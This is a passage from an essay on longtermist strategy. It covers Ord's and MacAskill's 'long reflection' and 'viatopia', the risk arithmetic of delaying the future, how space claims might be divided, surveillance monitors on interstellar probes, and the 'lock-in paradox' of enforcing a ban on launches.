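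Toby Ord and William MacAskill would set aside time to consider these questions. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages for humanity. People would first reach existential security, then spend a period he calls the long reflection working out what the best future would be, and only then try to bring it about. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes the long reflection as a stable state in which people are safe from catastrophe and free to debate what a flourishing society would look like. Most people could carry on with their lives, provided nobody took a step that later generations couldn't reverse.

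Waiting would sacrifice very few resources. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but Ord estimates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what humanity could otherwise affect. A reflection of 10,000 years would therefore lose one part in 500,000. A 0.001 percent yearly risk of the waiting period ending in disaster would cause an expected loss 50,000 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies.

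How long people can reasonably reflect therefore depends on how safe they are while they do it. Suppose they would have a 30 percent chance of choosing a very good future if they decided at once, and a 70 percent chance after reflection. Waiting is better if the chance of completing the reflection is above about 43 percent. That requires the yearly risk of its being cut short to be below about 0.84 percent if the reflection takes a century, and below about 0.085 percent if it takes a thousand years. If people's moral views don't converge, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, reflection might not improve the choice.

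Viatopia, the waystation mentioned at the start, is a more recent idea of MacAskill's and doesn't require everyone to wait. He suggests such a society would have a very low risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish, keep many futures open and make its major decisions thoughtfully. A long reflection could be one form of viatopia. Another might be a busy, fast-growing civilisation that settled some star systems but kept the power to change course.

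A long reflection fails if somebody acts too early, whereas a viatopia could lose its options gradually, through many choices that each seem reasonable. For example, people might ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion or a political party, and so stop reconsidering their beliefs without anyone forcing them to.

### What has to stay open

Claims on space are the clearest case of something people might have to freeze, because people could divide space up quickly. *Carving up the future* points out that within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed how to split the Americas. They did this without maps, while Columbus still insisted that he had reached Asia. The people who already lived there had no say in the treaty.

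A group that left a century before everyone else and travelled at half the speed of light could reach about 2,000 stars before its rivals set out. The others could declare in advance that they wouldn't recognise its claims, but this would have little effect if star systems are as easy to defend as some writers expect. In that case, they would have to stop the launch or be able to control the settlers after they left.

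Police couldn't simply follow the probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The essay therefore argues for superintelligent surveillance on every probe to prevent violations as they happen. People would have to agree on the rules before the first probe left, and the monitors would have to keep enforcing those rules without help from home.

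A ban on all launches would be simpler, but it would need a very reliable enforcer. Suppose a million organisations could build a probe, and each had a one-in-100-million chance a year of launching one unnoticed. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1 percent a year, and the ban would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The enforcer would also have to prevent coups, permanent constitutions and the mass copying of digital voters, since any of these could settle the future before the reflection ended.

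MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. Robin Hanson has objected that holding the world still for so long would take a powerful world government, which might never agree to give up control. Officials could always say that humanity needed more time to think. Letting a minority of the world's blocs end the ban might help. If ten independent blocs each decided every 20 years whether to renew it, for example, and any four could end it, no government could prolong it alone. But four impatient blocs could end it too soon.

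A fixed end date would remove the officials' excuse, but rivals who knew the date would prepare to race for the stars on that day, and some would be tempted to leave just before it. An agreement on how to divide space would weaken that temptation, but it would also settle in advance one of the largest questions that people had wanted time to consider.
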